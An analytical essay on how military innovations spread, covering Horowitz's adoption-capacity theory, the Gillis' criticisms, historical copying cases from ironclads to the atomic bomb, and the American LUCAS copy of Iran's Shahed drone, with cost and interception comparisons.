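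Gilli and Gilli's most important criticism is that Horowitz assumed every group had a reason to want to use suicide attacks, and so treated each non-adopter as unable to adopt them. They added a rough measure of need, the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army a group was fighting. Groups that faced more heavily armoured enemies were more likely to use suicide attacks. After they added this measure, the effect of a group's age was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in seven of nine models. They also found that 77 percent of suicide attacks struck military, police or political targets, which are usually well guarded.

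Horowitz objected that the attackers rarely targeted tanks and that the data on armour stopped in 2001. The measure is crude, since an army with many armoured vehicles may still guard its police stations badly. But the point about motive is sound, and nuclear weapons are an example. South Korea gave up its nuclear programme once the United States extended its protection, whereas North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, built a bomb. Judging by capacity alone, one would have expected the reverse. Horowitz himself considers capacity a necessary but not sufficient part of the explanation.

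### Drones before and after 2022

Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, argue that advanced weapons require laboratories, test facilities and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other fields, and that a military needs suitable organisation and infrastructure to use them. They examined surveillance drones, combat drones and loitering munitions, which search an area for a target and then dive into it. Even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt such systems. They concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were greatly exaggerated.

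In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) compiled the first systematic data on which countries acquire drones. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorist threat were more likely to seek them. Democracies and autocracies were more likely to develop armed drones than regimes with features of both. Technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated types. These results support the Gillis' view that advanced drones are hard to acquire, but they also show that demand matters, as the Gillis had argued about terrorism.

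The Gillis' general conclusion has not held in the drone wars since 2022. Iran produced a one-way attack drone despite sanctions, Russia adopted it, and the United States copied it. Ukraine built a large drone industry. The Gillis were wrong partly because they expected that other fields could not supply the necessary knowledge. That remains plausible for a combat drone that has to do the work of a fighter aircraft, but makers of cheap drones could take engines, cameras and satellite-navigation receivers from civilian industry. This fits Horowitz's claim that technology with a civilian market spreads faster.

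Their argument about organisation still holds, but in a weaker form. A one-way drone needs no runway or pilot, but an army that relies on small drones still needs trained operators, repair workshops and constant changes to keep ahead of jamming. Russia had far more industry than Ukraine, yet it had to learn small-drone tactics from Ukrainian troops.

The point about motive holds up best. Iran and Ukraine both faced enemies with much stronger air forces, so they had good reason to try a cheap drone. The United States could easily have afforded one years before it first used one in combat in 2026, but it already had missiles that could do more. The delay is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't adopt one.

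Prestige may also have slowed adoption. Horowitz cites research by Theo Farrell on the Irish Army after independence, which suggests that militaries often imitate more powerful ones even when this does not serve their interests. He thinks some militaries may prefer a few advanced crewed aircraft to many disposable aircraft for similar reasons. If so, copying a weaker state's method is harder than the method's cost suggests, because officers have to accept that a lower-status military has found a better one.

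### What Horowitz expected of AI

In his 2018 article, Horowitz compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. He called it an enabling technology, meaning one used in many others, and thought it misleading to treat it as a weapon. He also did not count it as a military innovation, because no military had yet changed how it fought to make use of AI. He analysed only narrow AI, systems for specific tasks such as recognising objects in images.

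Horowitz used the Reaper, an American armed drone that a pilot flies by remote control, to show why the cost of AI is hard to estimate. A version that flew itself could look identical from the outside, because the difference would be software. Software usually spreads more easily than hardware, but training the most capable systems takes a great deal of computing power. He reasoned that military AI would spread quickly if many countries could afford the training, and otherwise mainly through trade, agreements between governments or espionage. He identified computing power as a possible barrier four years before the American chip controls.

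A second uncertainty was whether civilian companies would drive the technology. If they did, Horowitz expected leads to be short. Companies would sell their products abroad, rivals would copy them, and some developers would publish their work, as Google had done with its TensorFlow software in 2015. Many countries would compete, so the contest would resemble the one over steel and chemicals in the late 19th century more than the two-sided race to the moon. Militaries with systems of similar quality might then try to win by fielding more of them.

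In the alternative scenario, the most important uses would have no civilian equivalent. His main example was software that coordinates an entire battle at machine speed. Military systems would also need special protection against hacking and deception. Such technology would spread slowly and favour powers such as the United States, China and Russia. The leader would face the greatest risk, because a military that believes it is ahead finds it hard to argue for disruptive change.

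Civilian companies did come to drive AI, and finished models now spread as downloads, much as the first scenario implied. But Horowitz had also warned that the cost of computing might exclude all but the richest companies and countries, which describes the training of frontier models fairly well. Both predictions have come partly true, for different stages of the technology. He also doubted that any country would get far enough ahead in artificial general intelligence (AI able to handle a broad range of problems) to secure the benefits before others caught up. This directly challenges premise 4, though he offered it as a judgement outside the scope of his analysis.

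His later work has focused on quantity in warfare. In 2018 he thought AI could help make quantity important again. His articles with Schwartz and Kahn describe this as already happening, with AI as only one of several causes.

### Three examples on the two axes

The theory's two variables can help sort the technologies in the debate over chips. The placements below are rough because nobody has measured these technologies the way Horowitz measured his cases.

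A one-way attack drone is cheap, at around $35,000 for a Shahed, and requires fairly little reorganisation, because crews can launch it from the ground and don't have to bring it back. It therefore belongs with the innovations that spread fastest and help challengers most, without giving anyone a lasting lead. This depends somewhat on the adopter, since an air force whose senior officers are fighter pilots may find it awkward to fit the drone into its organisation, whereas a state with hardly any air force has less to give up. Under the theory, a state with ten drones and a state with ten thousand would both count as adopters, although ten thousand drones cost $350 million and a country also needs the factories to replace them.

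Training a frontier model is extremely expensive but demands little change from an army, because a company does the work. This puts it closest to nuclear weapons, with slow diffusion and an advantage for states that are already rich. As with nuclear weapons, latecomers can enter as the cost of reaching a given level falls, but that cost probably falls much faster for AI. If efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, the central estimate that Kembery cites, a capability that first cost $1 billion in computing would cost about $31 million after five doublings, or 42 months, even if chip prices did not fall.

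The fit is imperfect because the two parts of financial intensity, commercial use and unit cost, have opposite effects. Frontier training is commercial, which should make it spread quickly, but commercial competition has also encouraged companies to spend more on each new model, which should slow its spread. The comparison with railways does not settle the matter, because every country that wanted a railway had to lay its own track, whereas one company can train a model that everyone else then copies. The first copy may cost a billion dollars and the second almost nothing, so "unit cost" has no single meaning here.

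A ministry or army that uses a downloaded model needs few chips to start, perhaps 30 for one copy. A thousand copies would need 30,000, which is more than some very large training runs use. The same model can therefore be cheap or expensive to adopt, depending on how many copies an organisation runs.

How much an adopter must reorganise depends on the task. Project Maven, an American programme that began by using AI to sort drone footage, was relatively easy to accept because it did not threaten high-status careers or change how the services operated. A ministry that uses a model to translate documents is in a similar position. An army that wants a model to help plan operations must reorganise more. It must decide who checks the model's proposals and who answers for mistakes, and it must train and promote officers who understand both the model and the fighting.

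In that harder case, the country that trained the model may have no advantage in using it, just as the Royal Navy gained no lasting advantage from inventing the carrier. Chip controls can make training and large-scale use more expensive, but they don't make a rival's army less adaptable. The theory implies that a flexible army with last year's model could outperform a rigid one with this year's. The evidence for this is thin, however, because Horowitz's only case of a cheap but organisationally demanding innovation is suicide terrorism, which is also the case that the Gillis' criticisms weaken most.

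## How often have strong states copied weaker ones, and what happened to their lead?

The United States has rarely copied an enemy's weapon. In *Iran's Drone Advantage*, Horowitz and Kahn find "only a handful of examples" of it copying any foreign system in the last 80 years. American agencies worked hard to obtain Soviet equipment, but mostly to learn how to defeat it. The one exception Horowitz and Kahn describe is a folding float bridge, used to get troops and vehicles across a river quickly, which US Army engineers developed in the early 1970s from photographs and sketches of a Soviet one. They know of nothing similar in the half century between that bridge and the US copy of the Shahed.

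How rare this is depends on what counts as copying. American forces have often adopted designs from weaker allies. The Air Force flew the B-57, an American-built version of Britain's Canberra bomber, and in 1986 the Navy began using the Pioneer, a reconnaissance drone of Israeli origin. In both cases the foreign company cooperated, so American engineers did not have to reconstruct the design from wreckage. The United States has also copied parts of weapons. The M60 machine gun, which entered American service in 1957, took its belt feed from a German gun of the Second World War. The claim is plausible for whole weapons copied from an enemy, but it rests on expert judgement, not a systematic count. The 80-year period also begins just too late to include the American copy most like the Shahed's.

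### The American flying bomb

On the night of 12 June 1944, Germany, which was by then losing the war, began launching V-1 flying bombs at London. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft with a one-ton warhead that flew a preset course for up to about 150 miles and then dived. It was cheap, quick to build and inaccurate. The United States had tried a similar weapon, the Kettering Bug, in the First World War.

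The Americans copied the V-1 quickly. *The JB-2 and the Dawn of the Sled Track* (Mailes, 2024) recounts that a cargo plane brought battered V-1 parts to Wright Field in Ohio on 9 July. Three weeks later, engineers there had a duplicate engine running. Ford built the engines and Republic Aviation the airframes, and on 8 September Republic delivered the first complete missile, the JB-2. Getting it to fly took longer. The first one was launched on 12 October and fell into the Gulf of Mexico after two miles. Air University's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* counts 2 successes in 10 attempts by early December and 128 in 164 by the following June.

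The copy was also much cheaper than the American alternative. A JB-2 cost $8,620, while the flying bomb that the aircraft company Northrop was designing cost about $55,425. The Army Air Forces considered only two of ten test flights of Northrop's final version even partly successful. According to the Air University history, Northrop's mistake was to build a missile to the standards of an aircraft. The Americans avoided that mistake by copying the German design.

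General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, raised the order from 1,000 missiles to 75,000 and wanted to be able to launch 500 a day by January 1946. At $8,620 each, 75,000 missiles would have cost nearly $650 million, excluding launchers and transport. Officials estimated that the whole programme would cost $1.5 billion and take up a quarter of the Allied shipping assigned to Europe. One report predicted that the programme would cut bomb production by 17 percent. Arnold's commanders in Europe wanted the missile only if it did not significantly reduce their supply of bombs, shells and men, and General Carl Spaatz preferred to spend the effort on better bombsights. In January 1945 the War Department decided against mass production.

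The Army Air Forces then made smaller plans, but the end of the war cut them short. By then, industry had delivered about 1,385 missiles. American forces never fired one in combat, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Republic/Ford JB-2 Loon (V-1 Buzz Bomb)*. The copy did not affect the American lead in the war, though it taught engineers a good deal about guided missiles. The Navy launched its version from submarines until 1950, when it moved on to a more advanced missile. The United States had the capacity to adopt the flying bomb but lacked a strong reason to, since its bombers could already reach Germany.

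### French ideas and British shipyards

In the 19th century, Britain had the largest navy and France the second largest, so France had more reason to look for something new. Sir Baldwin Walker, who oversaw the design of British warships, argued in 1858 that Britain had no interest in introducing a change that would force it to replace its many ships at great cost. But once a rival made such a change, he argued, Britain had to follow at once.

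Explosive shells had made wooden warships vulnerable, so during the Crimean War the French navy protected slow floating gun platforms with iron plates. In October 1855 these withstood Russian fire at Kinburn, on the Black Sea. The naval architect Henri Dupuy de Lôme then designed the *Gloire*, a wooden ship with iron armour about 12 centimetres thick. France launched it in November 1859, and it was the first ocean-going ironclad.

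Britain had ordered HMS *Warrior* in response six months earlier. The *Warrior* entered service in 1861, about a year after the *Gloire*, and was a better ship. It was faster and larger, displacing about 9,100 tons to the *Gloire*'s 5,600. Its hull was iron as well as its armour, and the iron hull allowed a longer ship with watertight compartments. French engineers could design iron hulls too, and France built one in the same programme. But French industry could not supply enough iron to build a whole fleet that way, while British yards had been building iron merchant ships for years. France began with more ironclads under construction, but by the late 1860s Britain had the stronger ironclad fleet.

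The ironclad sharply reduced the value of the wooden battleships that had given Britain its lead. Britain rebuilt that lead because it could build more and better ironclads than France, which had the idea first. This example supports controlling chips more than it supports keeping designs secret. It also shows that recovering a lead can be expensive, even for a country with the better industry.

In the 1880s, French theorists known as the Jeune École, or "young school", proposed a much cheaper way to challenge Britain at sea. Admiral Théophile Aube and the journalist Gabriel Charmes argued that many small torpedo boats could drive battleships away from the French coast while fast cruisers attacked British trade. One battleship cost as much as dozens of torpedo boats. Aube became navy minister in 1886 and shifted money from battleships to torpedo boats. France contributed a theory of how a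 weaker navy could use these weapons, but it had little lead in the hardware. An English engineer, Robert Whitehead, had developed the self-propelled torpedo in Austria-Hungary, and British yards were among the leading builders of torpedo boats.

The boats did poorly in open water, where they rolled badly and exhausted their crews. They still worried the Royal Navy, whose first countermeasure, a small gunboat, was too slow to catch them. In 1892 Admiral John Fisher, then in charge of buying ships, asked the firms that built torpedo boats for something larger and faster. The result was the "torpedo boat destroyer", soon shortened to destroyer. HMS *Havock* reached about 26 knots in its trials in 1893, and by the middle of the decade the Admiralty had ordered some forty destroyers. The destroyers carried both guns and torpedoes, so they could do the French boats' job as well as stop them.

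Britain again turned a French idea to its own advantage, helped by shipyards experienced in building small, fast ships. But it did not fully regain its old position. Torpedoes and mines made it dangerous to keep a fleet close to an enemy's ports, and the Royal Navy gave up its traditional close blockade before 1914. The destroyer had countered the torpedo boat, but the submarine, which France had also pioneered, revived the Jeune École's plan to attack British trade. In the spring of 1917, German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them.

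### Copying the leader

Weaker states usually copy stronger ones. In 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after missions against Japan. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept them. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber in the world, and in 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to copy it. American manufacturers measured aluminium sheet in inches and Soviet ones in millimetres, so the engineers repeatedly had to choose between a part that was slightly too heavy and one slightly too weak. The copy, the Tu-4, had Soviet engines and guns. It first flew in May 1947, and Soviet factories built about 850.

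By the time the Tu-4 was available in numbers, the United States was moving on to jet bombers. Although the copy was a generation behind, it could reach American cities on a one-way flight, and this new danger helped persuade the United States to invest in air defences.

The Sidewinder missile was far simpler. It steered towards the heat of an enemy aircraft's engine and had few moving parts. In 1958, Taiwanese pilots fired Sidewinders at Chinese fighters, and by the usual account one missile lodged in its target without exploding. China passed it to the Soviet Union, which put its own version, the K-13, into service within about three years. North Vietnamese pilots soon fired K-13s at American aircraft. The United States kept an advantage by improving the Sidewinder, so the copiers had to keep working too.

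The atomic bomb is the case closest to the reasoning behind chip controls. The American monopoly lasted four years, from summer 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The Soviet bomb closely followed an American design that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American project, had passed to Moscow. But the historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* that espionage saved the Soviet Union only one or two years. It still had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium, and the shortage of uranium was a major reason this took as long as it did. Scarce material slowed a country that already had the leaked information, much as advocates of chip controls would expect.

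But the scarcity of uranium delayed the Soviet Union less than some had hoped. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years. The American monopoly was also hard to use. It did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in mid-1948, when the United States had only about 50 bombs. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the United States went on to test a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed again within a few years.

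### Does complexity protect the leader?

In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), Gilli and Gilli argue that rising states gain less from the leader's research than they did a century ago. Many scholars have assumed that these states enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" because they can use that research without paying for it. Gilli and Gilli compare China's rivalry with the United States to Germany's rivalry with Britain before the First World War. Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, the first within about three years. China struggled to match American stealth fighters, even though its engineers had far better communications and access to a global market in components. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to an exponential increase in the complexity of weapons, which outweighed the effects of globalisation.

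A simple calculation helps to explain why complexity matters so much. Suppose a weapon has n parts, it fails if any part fails, and each part works with probability p:

probability that the weapon works = pⁿ

If each part works 99.9 percent of the time, a weapon with 100 parts works about 90 percent of the time, but one with 1,000 parts works only 37 percent of the time. To raise that to 90 percent, the maker has to cut each part's failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. This exaggerates the problem, because real designs have backups and not every part is essential. But a copyist who makes every part almost as well as the original maker did can still end up with a much worse weapon.

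Jet engines are a good example of technology that is hard to copy. A stolen blueprint helps only so much, because a lot of the necessary knowledge is tacit, which means engineers and workers learn it through practice and cannot fully explain it. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." The Gillis' *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) points out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter such as the American F-35. It found China behind in engines, aerospace software and stealth.

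China has since made considerable progress. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22, and it has developed a second stealth fighter. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* argues that China has caught up with the West and in some respects overtaken it. The article opens with claims by Pakistan, which was flying Chinese-built fighters, to have shot down Indian aircraft. Those claims are weak evidence about the J-20, which took no part, and the result of one air battle also depends on missiles, radar and training. Still, the Gillis' argument fits the record better as an explanation of why catching up took so long than as a prediction that China will stay behind.

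Őzkan thinks the rising cost of fighter jets and missiles has pushed major powers to look for alternatives. If so, the complexity that keeps followers from copying the best weapons also makes those weapons expensive, which makes cheap ones more attractive, including to the leader.

The Gillis' argument applies to only part of the AI competition. Making advanced chips takes a great deal of tacit knowledge, which supports the premise that governments can deny those chips to others. But copying a file of model weights takes no such knowledge, so complexity does not protect the weights.

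### Emulating underdogs

The phrase "emulation of the underdog" comes from "Emulating Underdogs", Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed's 2023 article in *Contemporary Security Policy* on how Russia adopted Ukraine's small-drone methods.

*Learning on the Fly* (Chávez, 2023) first contrasts how willing Russia and Ukraine were to lose drones. Russia entered the war with an almost entirely military-grade fleet. Such drones fly further and carry more than commercial ones, but they are scarce and hard to replace. Russia reportedly had only 20 of its Orion combat drones at the start of 2021. Commanders therefore used military-grade drones cautiously and saved them for important targets. One day after the invasion, Ukraine's defence ministry asked citizens to donate hobby drones. A commercial quadcopter cost about as much as a small supply of ammunition, and Ukrainian soldiers treated it as equally expendable.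 They sent quadcopters up whenever they wanted to find Russian troops or correct their own artillery fire.

Chávez thinks doctrine, the ideas that guide how an army fights, mattered more than equipment. Ukraine let small units change their tactics without waiting for orders, and accepted drones with unsecured radio links that could reveal the operator's position. She attributes this to necessity, since a weaker side must innovate to survive. Russian officers had seen small drones used in Syria and eastern Ukraine and had discussed using them before 2022, but this knowledge was evidently not enough to make the army adopt the method.

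About four months into the war, Russian ground units began to use commercial drones much as the Ukrainians did. Field commanders and soldiers pushed for the change, and some bought quadcopters with their own money. After meeting frontline troops in June, one Russian official complained that they were "like blind kittens" without drones. In October, the Russian company Almaz-Antey began large-scale production of a quadcopter.

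Imitation is hard to separate from each side's own learning in a case like this. Russia might have turned to small drones anyway as it ran short of large ones, and separatists in Donetsk had opened a school for commercial drone pilots in May. But Russian soldiers had seen the method work against them, and several asked for the same equipment, so imitation was probably an important reason for the shift.

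Russia then used its larger industry, as Britain had done with the ironclad. CNAS (2024) describes Ukraine as the consistent pioneer of new approaches and Russia as quick to adapt and able to scale up production beyond what Ukraine could match. Unlike Britain, Russia did not pull clearly ahead. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) found that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because each kept responding to the other's innovations. By April 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged Ukraine ahead in some areas and Russia in others, with both far beyond usual Western practice. Chávez and Swed have urged the United States and other democracies to prepare to use small drones as well as defend against them.

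### Comparing the cases

The table compares these cases. "Who led" means who led in the weapon or method, not in overall military power. The complexity ratings are rough judgements relative to the industry of the time.

| Weapon or method | Who led | Who copied or answered | Complexity | Time taken | What happened to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-going ironclad | France | Britain | High | About 1 year | Britain overtook France within a decade |
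| Torpedo-boat warfare | France, in theory | Britain, with the destroyer | Moderate | About 7 years | Britain stayed ahead at sea but gave up close blockade |
| V-1 flying bomb | Germany | United States | Low | 2 months to build, 11 to fly reliably | No effect, as the copy never saw combat |
| B-29 bomber | United States | Soviet Union | High | About 2 years to first flight | Narrowed, while the US moved to jets |
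| Atomic bomb | United States | Soviet Union | High, with scarce material | 4 years | The monopoly ended |
| Sidewinder missile | United States | Soviet Union | Low | About 3 years | Narrowed, while the US improved the missile |
| Folding float bridge | Soviet Union | United States | Low | About 10 years | No visible effect on the wider balance |
| Stealth fighter | United States | China | Very high | About 12 years between entries into service | Narrowed, by a disputed amount |
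| Small commercial drones | Ukraine | Russia | Low | About 4 months | Each side is ahead in some areas |

The copying times are not strictly comparable, because some run from the capture of a sample and others from the first use of the original. They also depend on how urgently the copier wanted its own version. The float bridge was much simpler than an atomic bomb, yet the American copy took longer, presumably because the United States saw little urgency.

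Famous cases also give too favourable a picture of copying. Historians write about the Tu-4 because it flew, but few people remember the T24, an American attempt to copy Germany's MG 42 machine gun during the Second World War. Its designers did not allow enough room for the longer American cartridge, the prototype kept jamming, and the Army dropped it. Weapons that a state examined and decided not to copy have left even less of a record. A table like this therefore cannot be used to calculate how often copying succeeds, and the typical attempt probably took longer and achieved less than those listed here.

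## What does the copying of Iran's Shahed drone show?

The Shahed-136 may itself be partly a copy. Altman (2026), in *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat*, traces it to an Israeli concept with German roots. The models usually suggested are Israel's Harpy and the DAR, which the German company Dornier designed in the 1980s. Both were small propeller-driven drones with triangular wings, built to crash into enemy radars. The Shahed strongly resembles them, but this does not prove that Iranian engineers worked from either design.

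The engine is a clearer case. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes it as a reverse-engineered clone of a German piston engine, the Limbach L550E. Many of the electronics were Western. CNN reported in January 2023 that 40 of the 52 components Ukrainian experts had removed from one Shahed appeared to come from American companies.

Iran combined parts that it could buy or copy into a weapon that flew about 1,000 miles and was cheap enough to lose, but it was not ahead in the components themselves. The American copy is therefore a less clear example of reverse diffusion than it first appears, because some of the technology had reached Iran from richer countries before the United States copied the design.

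According to CSIS, Yemen's Houthi movement was the first to use a Shahed-class drone, against Saudi Arabia in 2019. The design became famous three years later in Ukraine.

### Russia's Geran

Russia received its first Shaheds in mid-August 2022, and on 13 September Ukrainian forces found the wreckage of one marked with the Russian name "Geran-2". About two months later, Russian arms-industry representatives went to Iran and completed a $1.75 billion deal to make the drone at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. The deal gave Russia the original maker's help, which the United States did not have.

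Alabuga began by assembling Iranian parts. In 2023 a second factory, in Izhevsk, started building its own version, with a Chinese copy of the same German engine and Russian navigation equipment. The two factories often tried different solutions to the same problem. In November 2023, a Geran from Alabuga flew with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail. Ukrainian analysts thought the modem reported the drone's position over Ukraine's own phone network. If the signal stopped early, Russian planners could infer that air defences were nearby and route later drones around them. By June 2025, almost all Gerans carried a standard version of the modem. Other experiments were not adopted, such as a Geran with a Starlink satellite terminal that Ukraine shot down in September 2024.

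The navigation antennas changed fastest. Ukraine jams the satellite signals that a Geran uses to find its way. A receiver with several antenna elements can compare what reaches each of them and cancel interference from particular directions. CSIS gives a simple rule for how many sources of jamming it can resist:

sources resisted = antenna elements − 1

In mid-2023 the antenna on the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed, had four elements, enough to resist three jamming sources. By March 2025 some Gerans had 16 elements, enough to resist 15 sources. The factories could also install new parts quickly. Ukraine shot down one Geran on 15 October 2025, a week after its receiver was installed.

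From the summer of 2025, Russia added radios that pass signals from drone to drone, so that an operator could watch live video and redirect a Geran in flight. It also fitted heavier warheads and, on one version, a jet engine that doubled the top speed to about 300 miles per hour. But the Iranian airframe was too weak for the forces at that speed, and changing an airframe is slow even for a cheap drone. Russia had to design new airframes, which appeared in 2026 as the Geran-4 and Geran-5, and it made fewer attack drones while it converted the production lines.

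### The American copy

In December 2025, an American official told Altman's publication, TWZ, that the military "got hold of an Iranian Shahed" and reverse-engineered it. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Tapped to Bring Hivemind to LUCAS Drone Program* reports that the Shahed came from the battlefield in Ukraine. SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona, makes the FLM 136, a target drone that imitates the Shahed so that air-defence crews can practise against it. Simkins describes the American attack drone, LUCAS (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System), as a spin-off of the FLM 136. Apparently the Americans first copied the Shahed to learn how to defeat it, as they had done with Soviet equipment, and then armed the copy.

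SpektreWorks showed LUCAS in public in July 2025 (Parsch, *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, 2025). In December, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced a squadron to use it. *Iran's Drone Advantage* (Horowitz and Kahn, *Foreign Affairs*, March 2026) puts the time from concept to operational readiness at roughly 18 months, compared with an average of six years for American weapons.

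That is quick, but it excludes the time before work began. If LUCAS was ready in December 2025, the work began around the middle of 2024, some 21 months after the Shahed appeared in Ukraine, so the Americans took longer to start copying the drone than to copy it. They also deployed it before they had finished it. Schauer wrote on 3 December that nobody had yet built the warhead LUCAS would eventually carry (*Low-cost combat attack system tested at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground*, 2025). Either the squadron used a different warhead in February or engineers finished this one in under three months.

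KKrVA's *Who Copied Who*, from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, objects that LUCAS is not a technology transfer. That seems fair, since LUCAS is smaller than the Shahed and some LUCAS drones carry satellite links that the basic Shahed lacks. But emulation does not require technology transfer. The Americans took the general design and the idea of an expendable long-range weapon, and they set up a unit to fight with it.

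### When did the United States first use it?

Central Command confirmed the first combat use on 28 February 2026, the opening day of the American attack on Iran. Parsch dates it to March, probably as an approximation, since the campaign began on the last day of February.

The more serious competing claim is that American forces used LUCAS in Caracas on 3 January. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, repeated the claim from the website Defense Blog, which relied on sources in Venezuela and on residents' videos in which the engines sounded like a Shahed's. Other small piston engines sound similar, and Central Command's announcement in February implies that there had been no earlier use. The first confirmed use was therefore on 28 February, although an earlier one is possible. The February use was a first only for long-range drones, since American troops had already used the much smaller Switchblade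 300 in Afghanistan.

It is harder to establish how well LUCAS performed. An American official declined to tell Altman how many drones the military had launched or what they hit. Newdick's (2026) *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, called them "indispensable". Without figures for launches and hits, his praise is weak evidence of their performance, especially as only dozens were known to have been built by then, according to Militarnyi's *US Plans to Mass-Produce LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Used in Strikes on Iran*.

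The US military has lost at least one LUCAS in good enough condition for others to study. Sandboxx's *US Embraces Shanzhai With Copycat Iranian Drone* describes one that people in Iraq apparently recovered almost intact. In September, a Florida fishing boat brought back a drone resembling a LUCAS (Stassis (2026), *What a catch! Florida fishing boat reels in UAS resembling LUCAS drone*). Iran could in principle use recovered drones to copy the American improvements to its original design.

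### What $800 million buys

The table compares these drones with the Switchblade 600, a short-range American attack drone that the Pentagon rushed to Ukraine in 2022, and the Tomahawk cruise missile. SpektreWorks has not published detailed specifications for LUCAS, so the table uses the FLM 136's range and payload instead.

| Weapon | Range in miles | Payload | Price each | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
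| Shahed-136 | 940 to 1,240 | About 90 to 120 pounds, though some estimates are higher | $20,000 to $50,000 | Reportedly 10,000 a month before the war |
| Geran-2 | Similar, but shorter with heavy warheads | 110 to almost 230 pounds | Uncertain | Russian target of up to 1,000 a day in 2026 |
| LUCAS | 400 to 500 | 40 pounds | About $35,000 | Dozens by March 2026 |
| Switchblade 600 | Under 60 | A small anti-tank warhead | Up to $120,000 | No comparable figure |
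| Tomahawk | About 1,000 | About 1,000 pounds | About $2 million | About 100 a year |

Horowitz and Kahn wrote in Foreign Affairs that the Pentagon had reportedly fired some 400 Tomahawks, worth about $800 million, "to intercept Iranian drones and projectiles". The stated purpose is almost certainly wrong, because Tomahawks are built to hit ships and land targets and cannot intercept drones in flight. Small Wars Journal's *Shahed vs Clone* (2026), summarising a Defense One report, describes Central Command using Tomahawks together with LUCAS to attack Iran. Some may have hit drone launch sites, which would have prevented launches but is not interception. The number and price may still be right, and correcting the mistake makes the comparison with LUCAS more apt, since both are strike weapons.

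At $35,000 each, the same money buys 23,000 LUCAS drones:

$800,000,000 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 22,857

At 40 pounds each, the drones could carry about 914,000 pounds of payload, compared with about 400,000 pounds for 400 Tomahawks. But this assumes every drone arrives. If defenders stopped 80 percent of the drones and none of the Tomahawks, the drones would deliver only 183,000 pounds. If they stopped about 56 percent of the drones and none of the Tomahawks, both would deliver the same payload.

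Weight is a crude measure. Twenty-five small warheads are better than one large one against aircraft parked across an airfield, but much worse against a bunker. Drones that defenders shoot down can also be useful, because they use up interceptors that might have stopped a better missile.

Replacement time may matter more than price. At about 100 deliveries a year, 400 Tomahawks take four years to replace. Russia would need 23 days to build 23,000 Gerans if it met its target. The United States could not have bought 23,000 LUCAS drones in March 2026 at any price, because nobody was making them in those numbers.

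### Why Horowitz thinks numbers matter again

Horowitz's argument for precise mass starts from the falling price of accuracy, which lets weak states and armed groups afford precise weapons. They can also increase production within months because the parts are commercial. By contrast, the American F-35 fighter programme began in the mid-1990s and reached full production in 2021.

Defenders then face a bill that grows with every launch. A rough measure is the exchange ratio:

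exchange ratio = (price of interceptor × interceptors fired per drone) ÷ price of drone

A $4 million Patriot interceptor costs about 114 times as much as a $35,000 Shahed, while a $125,000 Coyote interceptor costs about 3.6 times as much. Firing two interceptors at each drone to be safe doubles both ratios.

The price of the Shahed is uncertain. Documents leaked from the Russian programme in 2024 reportedly showed Iran charging about $193,000 a drone on an order of 6,000, which is probably well above the cost of production. But a Patriot interceptor costs about 21 times even that sale price.

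The exchange ratio also omits the value of the drone's target. If a Shahed has an even chance of destroying a $100 million radar, the expected loss is $50 million, so a $4 million interceptor is worth firing. Horowitz's argument about interceptor stocks is stronger. Horowitz and Kahn report that the United Arab Emirates had counted 689 drones and 174 ballistic missiles aimed at it by 2 March, three days into the war. Lockheed Martin made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025. A country that uses Patriots on drones may have none left for ballistic missiles, which cheaper defences cannot stop.

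By the first week's figures in *Iran’s Drone Advantage*, Iran launched about 2,000 Shaheds. At $35,000 each, they cost $70 million. How much that achieves depends heavily on the share that defenders stop:

| Share stopped | Drones that get through | Attacker's cost for each one |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 400 | $175,000 |
| 90 percent | 200 | $350,000 |
| 97 percent | 60 | About $1.2 million |

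Ukraine has often stopped 80 percent of drones, the rate in the first row. Most of Iran's drones also failed to get through, but Horowitz and Kahn report that one drone attack killed six American service members and that Iranian strikes destroyed some American radars. They want the United States to use LUCAS for much of its long-range bombardment and save the Tomahawks for targets that need them. In March, they estimated that the United States spent less than 0.5 percent of its defence budget on fielding precise mass.

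### The sceptics and the falling cost of defence

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Antonio Calcara, Andrea and Mauro Gilli and two co-authors, makes the most developed case against a drone revolution. It treats air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which aircraft survive by avoiding detection and defenders respond by improving their sensors and weapons. Its study of the fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh finds that drones were vulnerable to capable air defences and needed support from other forces. It concludes that drones had not given attackers a general advantage over defenders or made weak states equal to strong ones.

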